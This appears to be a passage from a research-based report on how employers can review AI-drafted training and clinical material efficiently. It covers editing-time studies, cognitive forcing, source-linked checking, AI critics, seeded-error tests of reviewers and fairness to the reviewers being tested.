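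*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth study, compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written themselves and counted what a clinician would have to add or delete to turn one into the other. It didn't time anyone, although news reports cite it for the claim that editing can take longer than writing. In one set of messages, drafts from three small AI models contained about a quarter of what the clinicians wrote, and 7% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. This comparison probably overstates the editing needed, because a busy doctor will often accept a reply that differs from the one they would have written.

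Some of the differences were serious, though. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI draft suggested that she might need to change her diet because of the medicine. The doctor deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant. Like the air-pressure step, this question was missing from a draft that otherwise read well.

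Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft helps substantially only if the doctor edits less than 30% of it, and that editing 75% may take longer than writing from scratch. These are one experienced doctor's estimates, and Dartmouth lists actual editing time as a subject for future work.

Doctors often feel that AI drafts are saving them time when they aren't. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a randomised study in which access to AI drafts increased reading time and left reply time unchanged. In another study, reading and writing times didn't change, but doctors reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. Editing may be less tiring than writing from scratch, which is a real benefit. But employers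 can't rely on users' impressions to find out whether AI saves time.

### Exams, lessons and courses

Studies of teaching material found much larger savings. The most useful is *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (Law, So and colleagues, 2025), because the people who wrote and reviewed the questions logged their hours. A medical college in Hong Kong needed 100 questions for a professional exam. A panel of 26 experts wrote one set, and ChatGPT wrote another. The same six specialists reviewed both sets and sent them back for correction.

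| Stage | With AI (person-hours) | Without AI (person-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and prompts | 2.5 | 2 |
| Writing | 2 | 71 |
| Review | 15 | 17 |
| Corrections | 4 | 5 |
| Editing | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 24.5 | 96 |

Almost all of the time saved came from writing. Review took about as long as before, so its share of the total time rose from 18% to 61%. The specialists could have spent nearly six times as long reviewing the AI questions before the saving disappeared.

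The AI questions weren't as good, however. The reviewers found factual errors in six AI questions and four human ones, and judged that 14 AI questions and one human question were at the wrong level of difficulty. The AI questions also tested memory more and reasoning less, so some of the 71 hours had evidently gone into making harder questions. No one counted the errors that the reviewers missed, so the review may have needed more than the 15 hours it took.

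Two trials in England measured how long teachers spent planning lessons. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter* reports the more recent one, which randomly assigned 464 primary teachers to use or avoid Aila, an AI lesson planner. The Aila group spent about 2.5 hours a week on planning, compared with 3.3 hours for the other group, even though that group could use other AI tools. Independent teachers judged the Aila group's material to be no worse. In the earlier trial, reported in the foundation's *Teachers using ChatGPT*, planning time fell by 31%.

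These totals include the time teachers spent adapting the drafts, so they are more useful than a measure of drafting speed. But according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, the group used Aila for only about 7% of its lessons, which is fewer than two a week for a teacher who gives 25. Saving 49 minutes on two lessons is possible if they would otherwise have needed planning from scratch. Some of the difference may reflect teachers' expectations, since they recorded their own hours in weekly diaries and knew which group they were in.

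The time saving seems less certain outside trials. *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026) reports a survey in which half of teachers said AI had cut their workload, but only a third said it had cut their hours. One in ten said it had added to their workload.

Other timings agree with those from the Hong Kong exam but are weaker evidence. *A scoping review of the use of generative artificial intelligence tools* cites a study in which AI cut the time needed to draft exam scenarios from 1,190 person-minutes to 576. Bantidos, Dafli and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to make an interactive training case for a study of how medical students rate virtual heart patients. This took half a day, including two rounds of review by professors, while a similar case written by clinicians had taken a day and two afternoons. These were estimates from memory, and the professors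 who reviewed the AI case had already helped write the clinicians' case.

No published study appears to have compared how long workplace course designers take with and without AI, including review time. The closest source is a designer's essay, *More Powerful, Not Necessarily Faster*, which estimates that one hour of elaborate e-learning takes 80 to 150 hours to produce today, compared with 184 in a 2010 survey. The newer range comes from a mixture of industry sources, so the comparison is rough. The essay argues that AI speeds up outlines and text, but not building the course or the review and governance that large organisations require. If so, even a large saving on the script would cut the total project time only modestly.

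### When the saving survives

AI saves the most time when material is slow to write and quick to check. The Hong Kong experts took about 43 minutes to write each exam question, and the reviewers took a combined nine minutes to check it. A reply to a patient takes a minute and a half to write, so reading the AI draft uses up the little time it could save.

Low stakes also reduce the review time needed. If an error in a welcome course takes 15 minutes to fix, qLk/c in the checking model is 0.75, so a statement-by-statement review isn't worthwhile and a quick read is enough.

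Good sources can shorten a review as much as low stakes can. Suppose every statement in the packaging-line draft comes with the right page of the manual, and the reviewer finds errors four times as fast (k = 4). Half a minute on each statement catches as many errors as two minutes did before, so the review takes 100 minutes instead of 400. Without sources, the reviewer has to research each claim almost as if writing the module from scratch.

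AI can fail to save time on high-stakes training. Suppose a designer and a mechanic need 20 hours to write the lockout/tagout module by hand, and the factory then spends 100 minutes reviewing it. With AI, prompting and tidying take two hours, so AI saves time if the review takes less than about 20 hours, or six minutes a statement. At two minutes a statement, AI saves 13 hours. At the eight minutes that the risk of a 1,000-hour injury would justify, it takes seven hours longer than writing by hand.

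This comparison is slightly unfair to AI, because a mechanic's draft can also be wrong and may need more than a quick read. But a mechanic who writes the procedure beside the machine checks each step while writing, whereas with an AI draft the reviewer has to do all of that checking. If the factory allows only half an hour for the review, the module is ready in two and a half hours, but eight or nine of its ten errors reach the workers.

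## Which ways of reviewing catch more errors?

A different way of checking may reveal some errors that extra reading time does little to catch. A mechanic would probably notice the missing air-pressure step within minutes by comparing the packaging-line module with a list of the machine's energy sources. Researchers have tested several ways of checking AI output, mostly on people judging short answers in a single sitting. The best results come from asking reviewers for written reasons and from putting the source passage beside each statement. Almost no trials have tested some of the methods that safety professionals recommend, such as trying the procedure at the machine.

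### Thinking of the answer before opening the draft

Reading a finished draft influences which steps a reviewer expects, so the mechanic could list the expected steps before opening it. Comparing that list with the draft makes it easy to notice a step that appears in only one of them. This takes perhaps half an hour and is one of the few methods aimed directly at missing content.

It is a cognitive forcing function, a feature of a task that makes people think before they can go on. Much of the research on forcing functions for AI advice builds on an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer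 first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing groups picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% among those who saw the suggestion immediately. People without AI scored 49%, so forcing recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. Across all the meals, forcing made no difference to accuracy. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), forcing also made people less likely to follow the AI when it was right. Answering first worked no better than waiting or clicking.

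Later trials have had mixed results. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues asked 70 doctors to diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who gave their own answer first scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, a difference that wasn't significant. The doctors who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI alone averaged 87%, so following it was usually a good idea. The trial wasn't designed to test whether answering first helps people catch the AI's mistakes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which none of three forcing designs reduced bias from AI recommendations.

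Questions about the draft don't clearly help either. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans for office writing tasks and the drafts that followed from them. Three of the five plans contained a planted error. People who first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions missed fewer errors than people asked what would happen if a step changed. But they didn't miss significantly fewer than people who got no questions, and in an adjusted analysis they were less accurate than that group. Asking both kinds of question didn't help.

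Asking for written reasons worked better. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which students received eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that cited an invented theory. In the main comparison, 129 students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and about half also had to write a brief reason each time. Requiring reasons cut acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%. Acceptance of sound suggestions didn't differ significantly (86% with reasons, 81% without).

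Deciding on each suggestion separately made little difference by itself. Among students who only clicked "accept" or "reject" for each one, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% of those in another group who could accept everything at once. Many approval screens require a tick beside each slide, and this result suggests that the ticks add little.

Written reasons take time. Among students who didn't accept everything, the typical student spent about five minutes on the eight decisions when giving reasons and two minutes when not. At that pace, a reviewer would need about two hours to give reasons for all 200 statements in the packaging-line module. It makes more sense to require reasons only for statements that could get someone hurt or break the law.

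### Checking each statement against its source

Source-linked checking means that the designer attaches the relevant passage and page number to every statement, and the reviewer reads the two together.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested three kinds of support for reviewers by asking 162 members of the public to check AI answers about articles on endangered animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three passages picked out by a search program, and the third had an explanation written by an AI.

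| Support | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 64.7% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | about 40% | about 2% |

The last two columns are estimates from the study's averages. If d is the share of wrong answers that people caught, overall accuracy minus the acceptance rate equals 0.3 × (2d − 1). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (86%, 83% and 81%). But people with the AI explanation accepted nearly everything, so they did very well on correct answers and badly on wrong ones.

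Short passages cut the time people needed by more than a quarter without making them miss more errors. But on complicated answers, such as a summary of findings, people with the full article were the most accurate, perhaps because a short passage can leave out something that matters. The same could happen with a lockout procedure, where an exception may appear two pages after the rule, so the mechanic should have the whole manual, open at the right page.

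A citation supplied by the AI that wrote the draft is much weaker evidence. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten AI models that search the web and found that 30.6% distorted their sources. Readers seldom discover these distortions. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), 12 students judged answers from nine AI systems. They clicked on or hovered over fewer than a quarter of each system's references, yet were mostly satisfied with the answers. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) similarly concludes that people treat citations as signs that an answer is true rather than as sources to check.

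Labels that describe an answer's sources or the AI's confidence have little effect. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,151 people in which such labels slightly changed people's first impressions, but the effect vanished once they learned whether the answer was correct. Warren and colleagues also cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which people who opened the sources got better at judging when to rely on the AI.

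*AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. So a citation that only names a 300-page manual probably won't change what a busy reviewer does, but one that opens the right page might. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* describes software that links every sentence of a medical summary to the relevant part of its source. Clinicians found it easy to use, but the study didn't test whether they caught more errors.

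Reviewers also need to check the draft against the right source. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends that AI summaries show the date of each source document and separate recorded facts from the AI's interpretation. In a training module, the reviewer would see from the date that a statement rests on the factory's 2019 procedure, which may be out of date.

### Asking what is missing

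Source links can't expose an omission, because there is no statement to link. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* found that missing information was the main problem with AI summaries of patients' records. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes an AI-written hospital discharge summary that listed a patient's medicines but not why the doctors had chosen them. The summary was well written, and only a reader who knew what it should contain would have noticed that the reasons were missing.

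A checklist can supply that knowledge. For a lockout procedure, the questions might be what energy sources the machine has, where the worker cuts each one off, how the worker releases any stored energy, and how the worker confirms that the machine is de-energized. The reviewer should have to copy the draft's answer beside each question. The packaging-line module doesn't explain how to release stored air, so the reviewer would have to leave that answer blank.

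The same list can also guide drafting. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a system that summarised heart-failure patients' records by answering a fixed set of questions, with links to the sources. In a small pilot, doctors who relied on the summaries often finished their chart reviews faster, without losing accuracy. But the pilot didn't test whether reviewers could find omissions, and no published trial appears to have tested an omission checklist on AI-drafted training.

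Checklists have had mixed results in surgery. Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals introduced a checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths at 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the province had pressed hospitals to adopt checklists. The studies differed in many ways, but one plausible explanation is that some Ontario teams filled in the form without doing the checks.

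Writing a good checklist may take a day, but a factory can reuse it for every lockout module. The main danger is that the reviewer won't look for problems that aren't on the list. Someone who knows the machine should therefore use the machine's electrical and pneumatic diagrams to adapt the checklist, and the reviewer should still make their own list before using it.

### Accountability and a second reviewer

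Reviewers may check more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), participants did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors caused by relying on the aid.

In an earlier study of professional pilots, however, making them accountable had no clear effect (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998, *Automation Bias*). Pilots who already felt responsible for how they worked with the automation did double-check it more and make fewer errors. Professionals may already feel as accountable as an employer can make them. Money isn't an obvious substitute, since a small bonus had no effect in Beck's experiment.

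Holding reviewers accountable costs an employer almost nothing, so employers may do it instead of giving reviewers the time and authority they need, which would only create another moral crumple zone. Mechanics have a reason to read closely if they must explain each dangerous error they miss, but having to explain each delay gives them a reason to just sign. In The Safety Mag's *The AI Already at Work in Canadian Workplaces*, the head of a company that sells safety-auditing software recommends naming the responsible person in advance and recording what the AI suggested and who decided. This advice is sensible, but it is a vendor's opinion rather than a research finding.

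Adding a second person does not necessarily catch more errors. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss a problem that the automation had missed, and to follow the automation's advice when other instruments contradicted it. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow contradicted advice, but no less likely to miss problems the automation had missed.

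Reviewers may catch more errors if they work separately. When two annotators independently checked the same dictated notes in Zhou's study, the second annotator increased the number of errors found by almost a third on average. Checking notes differs from working in a flight simulator, so the comparison is loose, but the result suggests that the mechanic and the safety manager should each finish before seeing the other's comments. This doubles the reading time, so a factory might reserve it for the most dangerous steps.

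### A second AI as critic

An AI critic, a model that checks another model's draft, can review a whole module in minutes. This makes it the fastest method here, and the results so far are promising.

The best evidence is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial in which 72 doctors assessed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's score on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The true gain could be about 1 to 14 points, and the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark score.

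This seems to conflict with Irons and colleagues' finding that an AI explanation made people miss more errors. But they told participants that the AI would check each answer, when they had actually instructed it to justify the answer. An AI that argues for the draft gives the reviewer a reason to stop looking, whereas a red light is a reason to look again. Employers should therefore instruct the critic to find faults, and they shouldn't treat a clean report as approval.

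AI critics also make mistakes. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) cites a 2024 test in which a version of GPT-3.5, specially trained to judge whether a source supported a statement, scored only about 80%, mostly because it missed nuances. Current models probably do better. The paper still recommends using automated checks to decide what people should look at first, and leaving high-stakes judgements to people with a scoring guide.

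A more serious problem is that two AI models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Using a critic from another vendor therefore only partly solves the problem.

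The critic may also miss an error because it has the same incomplete documents as the first AI. If nobody put the pneumatic diagram in the source folder, neither model is likely to mention the air left in the cylinders.

The draft can also influence a second AI that reviews it. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's supposedly independent list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of cases when the AI had seen the doctor's answer first, and in 3% when it hadn't. To look for missing steps, a designer should first give the second AI the manual and diagrams without the draft, and ask it to list the steps itself.

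### Trying the procedure at the machine

In a trial at the machine, a new worker should read each instruction aloud and do only what it states while the mechanic watches, because a new worker can't fill in a missing step from experience. On the packaging line, the worker would close the valve and find that the next instruction was to start the repair, even though the gauge still showed pressure in the cylinders.

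The mechanic has to check the draft on paper before the trial, because nobody should follow an unchecked lockout procedure on a real machine. During the trial, nobody reaches into the machine, and the mechanic stops the exercise before any step that could cause harm. The trial also tests the pictures, because if an illustration shows the padlock on the start button, the worker will try to put it there.

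No published trial appears to have measured how many errors this kind of review catches in AI-drafted training, so the case for it is based on professional practice and common sense. The Institute for Work & Health's *How to make AI healthier and safer for workers* (2026) recommends that workers and safety professionals help test AI systems, including with high-risk requests, though it covers workplace AI in general. In 3BL Media's *Evaluating AI Training Software for EHS*, a safety consultant recommends that experts check every safety protocol against current standards and the site's own rules, and warns that AI images may show protective equipment in the wrong place.

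A trial might take three people an hour each and stop the line while it runs. That is a lot for a module about office chairs, but reasonable for one about a machine that can cut off a hand.

### Spending the time where errors do most harm

In risk grading, the reviewer checks dangerous or legally binding statements fully and skims the rest. The checking-time model from the previous section shows how much this could help. Suppose that 40 of the packaging-line module's 200 statements are critical, and that 5% of the statements in each group are wrong. Suppose also that a missed critical error does harm equivalent to 1,000 hours of work, while any other error takes 33 minutes to fix. By the formula, the reviewer should spend eight minutes on each critical statement and half a minute on each of the others, or 400 minutes in total. Spending two minutes on every statement would also take 400 minutes.

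| | Two minutes for every statement | Time graded by risk |
|---|---|---|
| Critical errors that escape, on average | 0.27 | less than 0.001 |
| Other errors that escape, on average | 1.1 | 4.9 |

Grading by risk lets through about four more minor errors, but almost no critical ones. The real gain is probably smaller, because more reading time doesn't reveal every kind of error.

Somebody also has to sort the statements, and an error in a critical statement will get only half a minute of review if the statement is sorted as non-critical. Critical statements should include every step that controls energy, every number or time limit, every quiz answer about those steps, and anything the law requires or forbids. If the sorter is unsure, the statement should count as critical.

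### Won't this just become another box to tick?

Most of these methods make reviewing slower and more tiring, and people dislike that. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, cites an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people tended to avoid mental effort across many kinds of task. Reviewers who have to write reasons every week may soon start pasting in stock phrases. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to AI models, also warns that forcing people to think can sometimes make automation bias worse, and mentions the "alert fatigue" of doctors who see too many warnings.

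Even the most successful trial showed signs of this. Some of Tao's students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion, and about 16% of those who had to give reasons still accepted all eight suggestions. Only 14 of the students who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it might be false. Many of the others rejected it because it didn't suit their argument.

The written reasons still cut acceptance of flawed suggestions by more than a third, even counting the students who wrote filler. How much people like a method is a poor guide to how well it works. In the meal experiment, the more people trusted and liked the system, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. Ghosh's participants rated the combination of both kinds of question most helpful, although it didn't make them significantly more accurate.

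These trials were too short to show how long the benefit lasts. Buçinca's experiment took about 15 minutes, Irons's took 17, and Tao's was a single class activity. None of them tested people who were tired from reviewing dozens of modules, so the objection may well be right about what happens after a few months.

Employers can make it harder for reviewers to approve material without checking it. A reviewer can tick a box marked "checked against manual" in a second, but one who must enter the page number and the pressure limit printed there has to open the manual or invent an answer that a colleague could easily expose. Reviewers also have less reason to cheat if they must do this for 40 statements instead of 200. Employers can then plant errors in the drafts to test whether the checks still work.

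### A review for the packaging-line module

The procedure below combines these methods for the invented lockout/tagout module. The times are also invented, and the last column shows how strong the evidence is.

| Step | Who does it | Person-time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that the source folder holds the current manual, diagrams and American regulation | Safety manager | 30 minutes | Professional practice |
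| 2. List the machine's energy sources and the expected steps, and answer the quiz without its key, before seeing the draft | Mechanic | 45 minutes | Trials of similar methods, with mixed results |
| 3. Attach a source passage to every statement, mark the critical ones, and get a separate list of steps from a second AI | Designer | 2 hours | Trial evidence for source passages, indirect evidence for the AI list, practice for risk grading |
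| 4. Check the 40 critical statements separately and write a reason for each decision, while a second designer checks the other 160 | Mechanic, safety manager and second designer | 12 hours | Trial evidence for written reasons and source passages, indirect evidence for working separately |
| 5. Try the corrected procedure at the machine | New worker, mechanic and safety manager | 3 hours | Professional practice |
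| 6. Check the final version, including narration and pictures, and sign it by name | Safety manager | 30 minutes | Experiments on accountability, with mixed results |

Each of the four errors described at the start has at least one step suited to catching it. The safety manager should notice the British regulation in the source folder. The designer won't find a passage for the invented citation, because the report doesn't exist. The mechanic's quiz answers won't match the faulty key. The designer should notice the missing air-pressure step when comparing the draft with the mechanic's list, and the second AI's list and the trial at the machine give two more chances to catch it.

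The learning management system won't release the module until the mechanic and the safety manager have both approved the same version, so either can stop publication. The new worker can halt the trial at the machine. The production manager, who wants the line to start on Monday, has no vote. If the designer disagrees with an objection, the module stays unpublished until the manual, the regulation or the machine's manufacturer settles the question, and only the person who raised the objection can mark it resolved. Any later change to a critical statement cancels both approvals. None of the trials gave a reviewer the authority to stop anything, so these powers are based on professional practice and the logic of the job.

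The whole review takes 18 hours and 45 minutes of staff time. Prompting and tidying add two hours, bringing the total for the AI-drafted module to 20 hours and 45 minutes. The handwritten module in the previous section took 21 hours and 40 minutes, so the factory saves 55 minutes.

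## How can an employer tell whether its reviewers are really reviewing?

The review procedure for the packaging-line module takes nearly 19 hours of staff time. A factory can't tell from the approval log in its learning management system whether reviewers spend those hours checking, because the log contains only a name, a date and the word "approved" for each module.

Police departments that draft reports with AI have the same problem. Axon, the maker of Tasers, sells Draft One, which turns audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report for the officer to edit and sign. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, requested records from police departments and found that Draft One logged only three kinds of activity: requesting a draft, signing a statement of responsibility and changing the settings. An entry from Bishop, California, shows that an officer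 requested a draft and signed the statement on the same day, but not what the officer read or changed in between.

Even a log of individual decisions can make rubber-stamping look like real review. The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, describes a hiring manager who clicks to reject job applicants because an automated process gave them low scores. The ICO calls this rubber-stamping, even though a person made every rejection.

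### Time, edits and rejections

The easiest evidence to get comes from data that most editing software already collects. Time per page is useful mainly for identifying the worst cases. In simulations covered by O´Kane and colleagues, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one AI-drafted note, so a reviewer who approves a 60-slide module in 40 seconds can't have read it. But a long time proves little, because the reviewer may have left the file open while answering emails. A short time can also mislead, because a mechanic who prints the procedure and takes it to the machine may spend only two minutes on screen.

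The edit rate, or the share of a draft's words that the reviewer changes, is harder to interpret. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 doctors used software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. In the 960 notes with editing data, doctors typically changed 9% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the notes unedited. One doctor changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%.

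Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, recommends treating a doctor who stops editing as a warning sign rather than a gain in productivity. However, the same doctors rated 356 of the drafts for errors and had no concerns about 68% of them, so every unedited note may have been sound. The ear, nose and throat specialists edited most heavily, typically changing about a third of the words, yet they gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, so their edits were probably stylistic.

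Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes comparing drafts with submitted reports to find out how accurate the software is. A police chief could use the same comparison to judge how carefully officers review the drafts. A low edit rate is therefore as ambiguous as the British tutors' high approval rate, because it could mean either that the drafts were accurate or that the officers didn't check them properly.

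The edit rate also doesn't measure how much each change matters. Adding the missing air-pressure step would change less than 1% of the packaging-line module, but it might save a mechanic's hand. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* points out that scores for a whole note don't show what content changed. An employer would learn more by counting changes of meaning separately from changes of wording.

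Setting a target for edits makes the amount of editing a worse measure of review, because reviewers can meet the target with pointless changes. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), a police department can require officers to change 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words before they submit a report. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer could meet the target by swapping two paragraphs.

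Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking how the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes change over time. This is a better use of the data because it compares doctors with their own past habits. If a reviewer's edits fall sharply, the employer has reason to look more closely, though the AI model may simply have improved.

Rejection rates have a similar weakness. If one draft in ten deserves rejection, the chance that 50 drafts in a row are all sound is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰), so a reviewer who approved all 50 almost certainly let a bad one through. If only one in 100 deserves rejection, that chance is about 61%. The employer can't tell how many drafts deserved rejection unless somebody else has checked them. A quota for rejections would only push reviewers to turn down good drafts.

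### Fake bombs and squirrel spies

An employer can plant errors in training drafts and measure what share its reviewers catch, as researchers do. Airports have used the same idea for decades. Their X-ray machines add pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the images of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4%. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added picture.

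Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these fake threats, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores on the fakes predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. So the fakes were a useful measure of real performance, even though screeners in an earlier study thought about a third of such images looked unrealistic.

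Draft One has a cruder version. A police department can switch on a setting that inserts obvious errors into each draft, and the officer can't copy or submit the report until the errors are gone. One example in Axon's guide is a sentence about an international spy network of highly trained squirrels.

An officer can notice the squirrels without knowing anything about the incident, so removing them shows only that somebody looked at that part of the page. If an officer misses one, the software blocks the report, and the officer can go back and look for it. The guide's list of logged events doesn't include missed errors, so the setting seems to block reports rather than measure how often an officer catches errors.

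Few departments seem to have wanted even this much. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, quotes Axon's chief executive conceding that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". No later figure seems to be public.

The ICO's *Human review* suggests "mystery shopping exercises" that use deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. It covers AI decisions that affect people's data rights rather than training, and it reports no results. No published study appears to have tested reviewers of workplace courses with planted errors.

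### How to run a seeded test

The person who runs the test should know the subject but not review the module. The tester saves a clean copy of the draft and puts the errors into a second copy. In Buser's airport study, fakes appeared in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a module with 200 statements would get about six errors.

The seeded errors should resemble the ones AI drafts contain, such as a rule from the wrong state, a plausible citation to a report that doesn't exist, a changed pressure limit or a wrong answer in the quiz key. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* similarly recommends a large collection of fake threats representing the items screeners have to find. For a few of the errors, the tester should delete a necessary step and any later mention of it. If every seeded error were a false statement, a reviewer who reads closely but never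 checks for omissions would get a misleadingly high score.

The tester checks each planted error against the manual to make sure it is wrong. To hide the errors, the tester writes them in the same style as the rest of the draft, leaves no tracked changes and keeps the list of errors where the reviewer can't open it. The tester doesn't change the source documents, because the reviewer needs them to find the errors.

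The reviewer then works as usual, and the tester compares the comments with the list. Reviewers get credit for identifying an error but not for rewording the sentence around it, since several of Biro's doctors edited a faulty reply and left the mistake in. The tester also counts false corrections, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect catch rate by flagging every statement.

After the test, the designer transfers the reviewer's corrections of real errors to the clean copy and withdraws the seeded one. This is safer than removing the seeded errors from the reviewed file, because a deleted step leaves nothing to search for. A second person uses the list of seeded errors to confirm that the final version, including the narration and any translations, contains no planted false statements and is not missing any of the steps deleted for the test. The reviewers approve only this version,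 which is then the only one used for the trial at the machine.

The tester should show the reviewer each missed error the same day, next to the correct page of the manual. This also keeps the reviewer from remembering a false pressure limit as the true one.

Even with these precautions, a seeded error could reach workers, and the employer would then have written the dangerous instruction itself. Where a mistake could kill someone, the factory can test reviewers on a module it will never publish, but reviewers who guess this may read the module differently.

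Seeding also takes time. If the tester needs two hours, the test takes longer than the 55 minutes that AI saved on the packaging-line module, so a factory would probably seed only some of its modules.

### Small tests say little

A reviewer who finds seven of ten seeded errors has a measured catch rate of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 35% would find seven or more by luck in about one test in 40, and one whose true rate is 93% would find seven or fewer about as rarely. Even a score of ten out of ten is compatible with a true catch rate of 69%.

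| Seeded errors found | Measured catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| 28 of 40 | 70% | 53% to 83% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 79% |

The real uncertainty is larger, because a reviewer who is distracted for an hour may miss four errors in a row. A reviewer can also have a serious weakness that the total doesn't show. If all seven errors found were false statements and all three missed were omitted steps, the reviewer may be good at checking text but unable to spot omissions.

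A small employer can get a usable figure sooner by pooling the results of all its reviewers. The pooled figure measures how well the company's review process works, but it can't be used to rank individual reviewers.

### Fairness to the people being tested

Ranking individuals takes far more data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill rather than chance. They found that about 100 fake threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the fakes were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. That is acceptable as a first indication, but if the result has consequences for the person, they cite advice to reach at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9.

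Their formula for how reliability grows with the number of test items gives about 170 fakes for a reliability of 0.8 and 390 for 0.9. If course review worked the same way, a mechanic who reviewed one module a month with six seeded errors in it would take nearly a year and a half to reach 100 errors and more than five years to reach 390. One bad test is a poor basis for disciplining a mechanic because it mostly reflects bad luck.

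Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and the European Union requires extra training for those below a threshold. Extra training seems the better model for a factory. Penalties give reviewers a reason to flag everything, and they punish people for conditions the employer created. If reviewers with half an hour miss most of the seeded errors and reviewers with four hours find them, the factory should change the schedule.

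The company should also tell reviewers in advance that it runs tests and what it does with the results, but not which modules contain planted errors. The airport screeners knew they were being tested. A mechanic who discovers a secret test, perhaps after an hour on the phone to a manufacturer about a valve that doesn't exist, may stop trusting the company and stop raising queries. Knowing about the tests may make reviewers more careful than usual, which would raise the measured catch rate. That hardly matters if the tests continue, because workers benefit from the extra care.

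### Estimating the errors that nobody found

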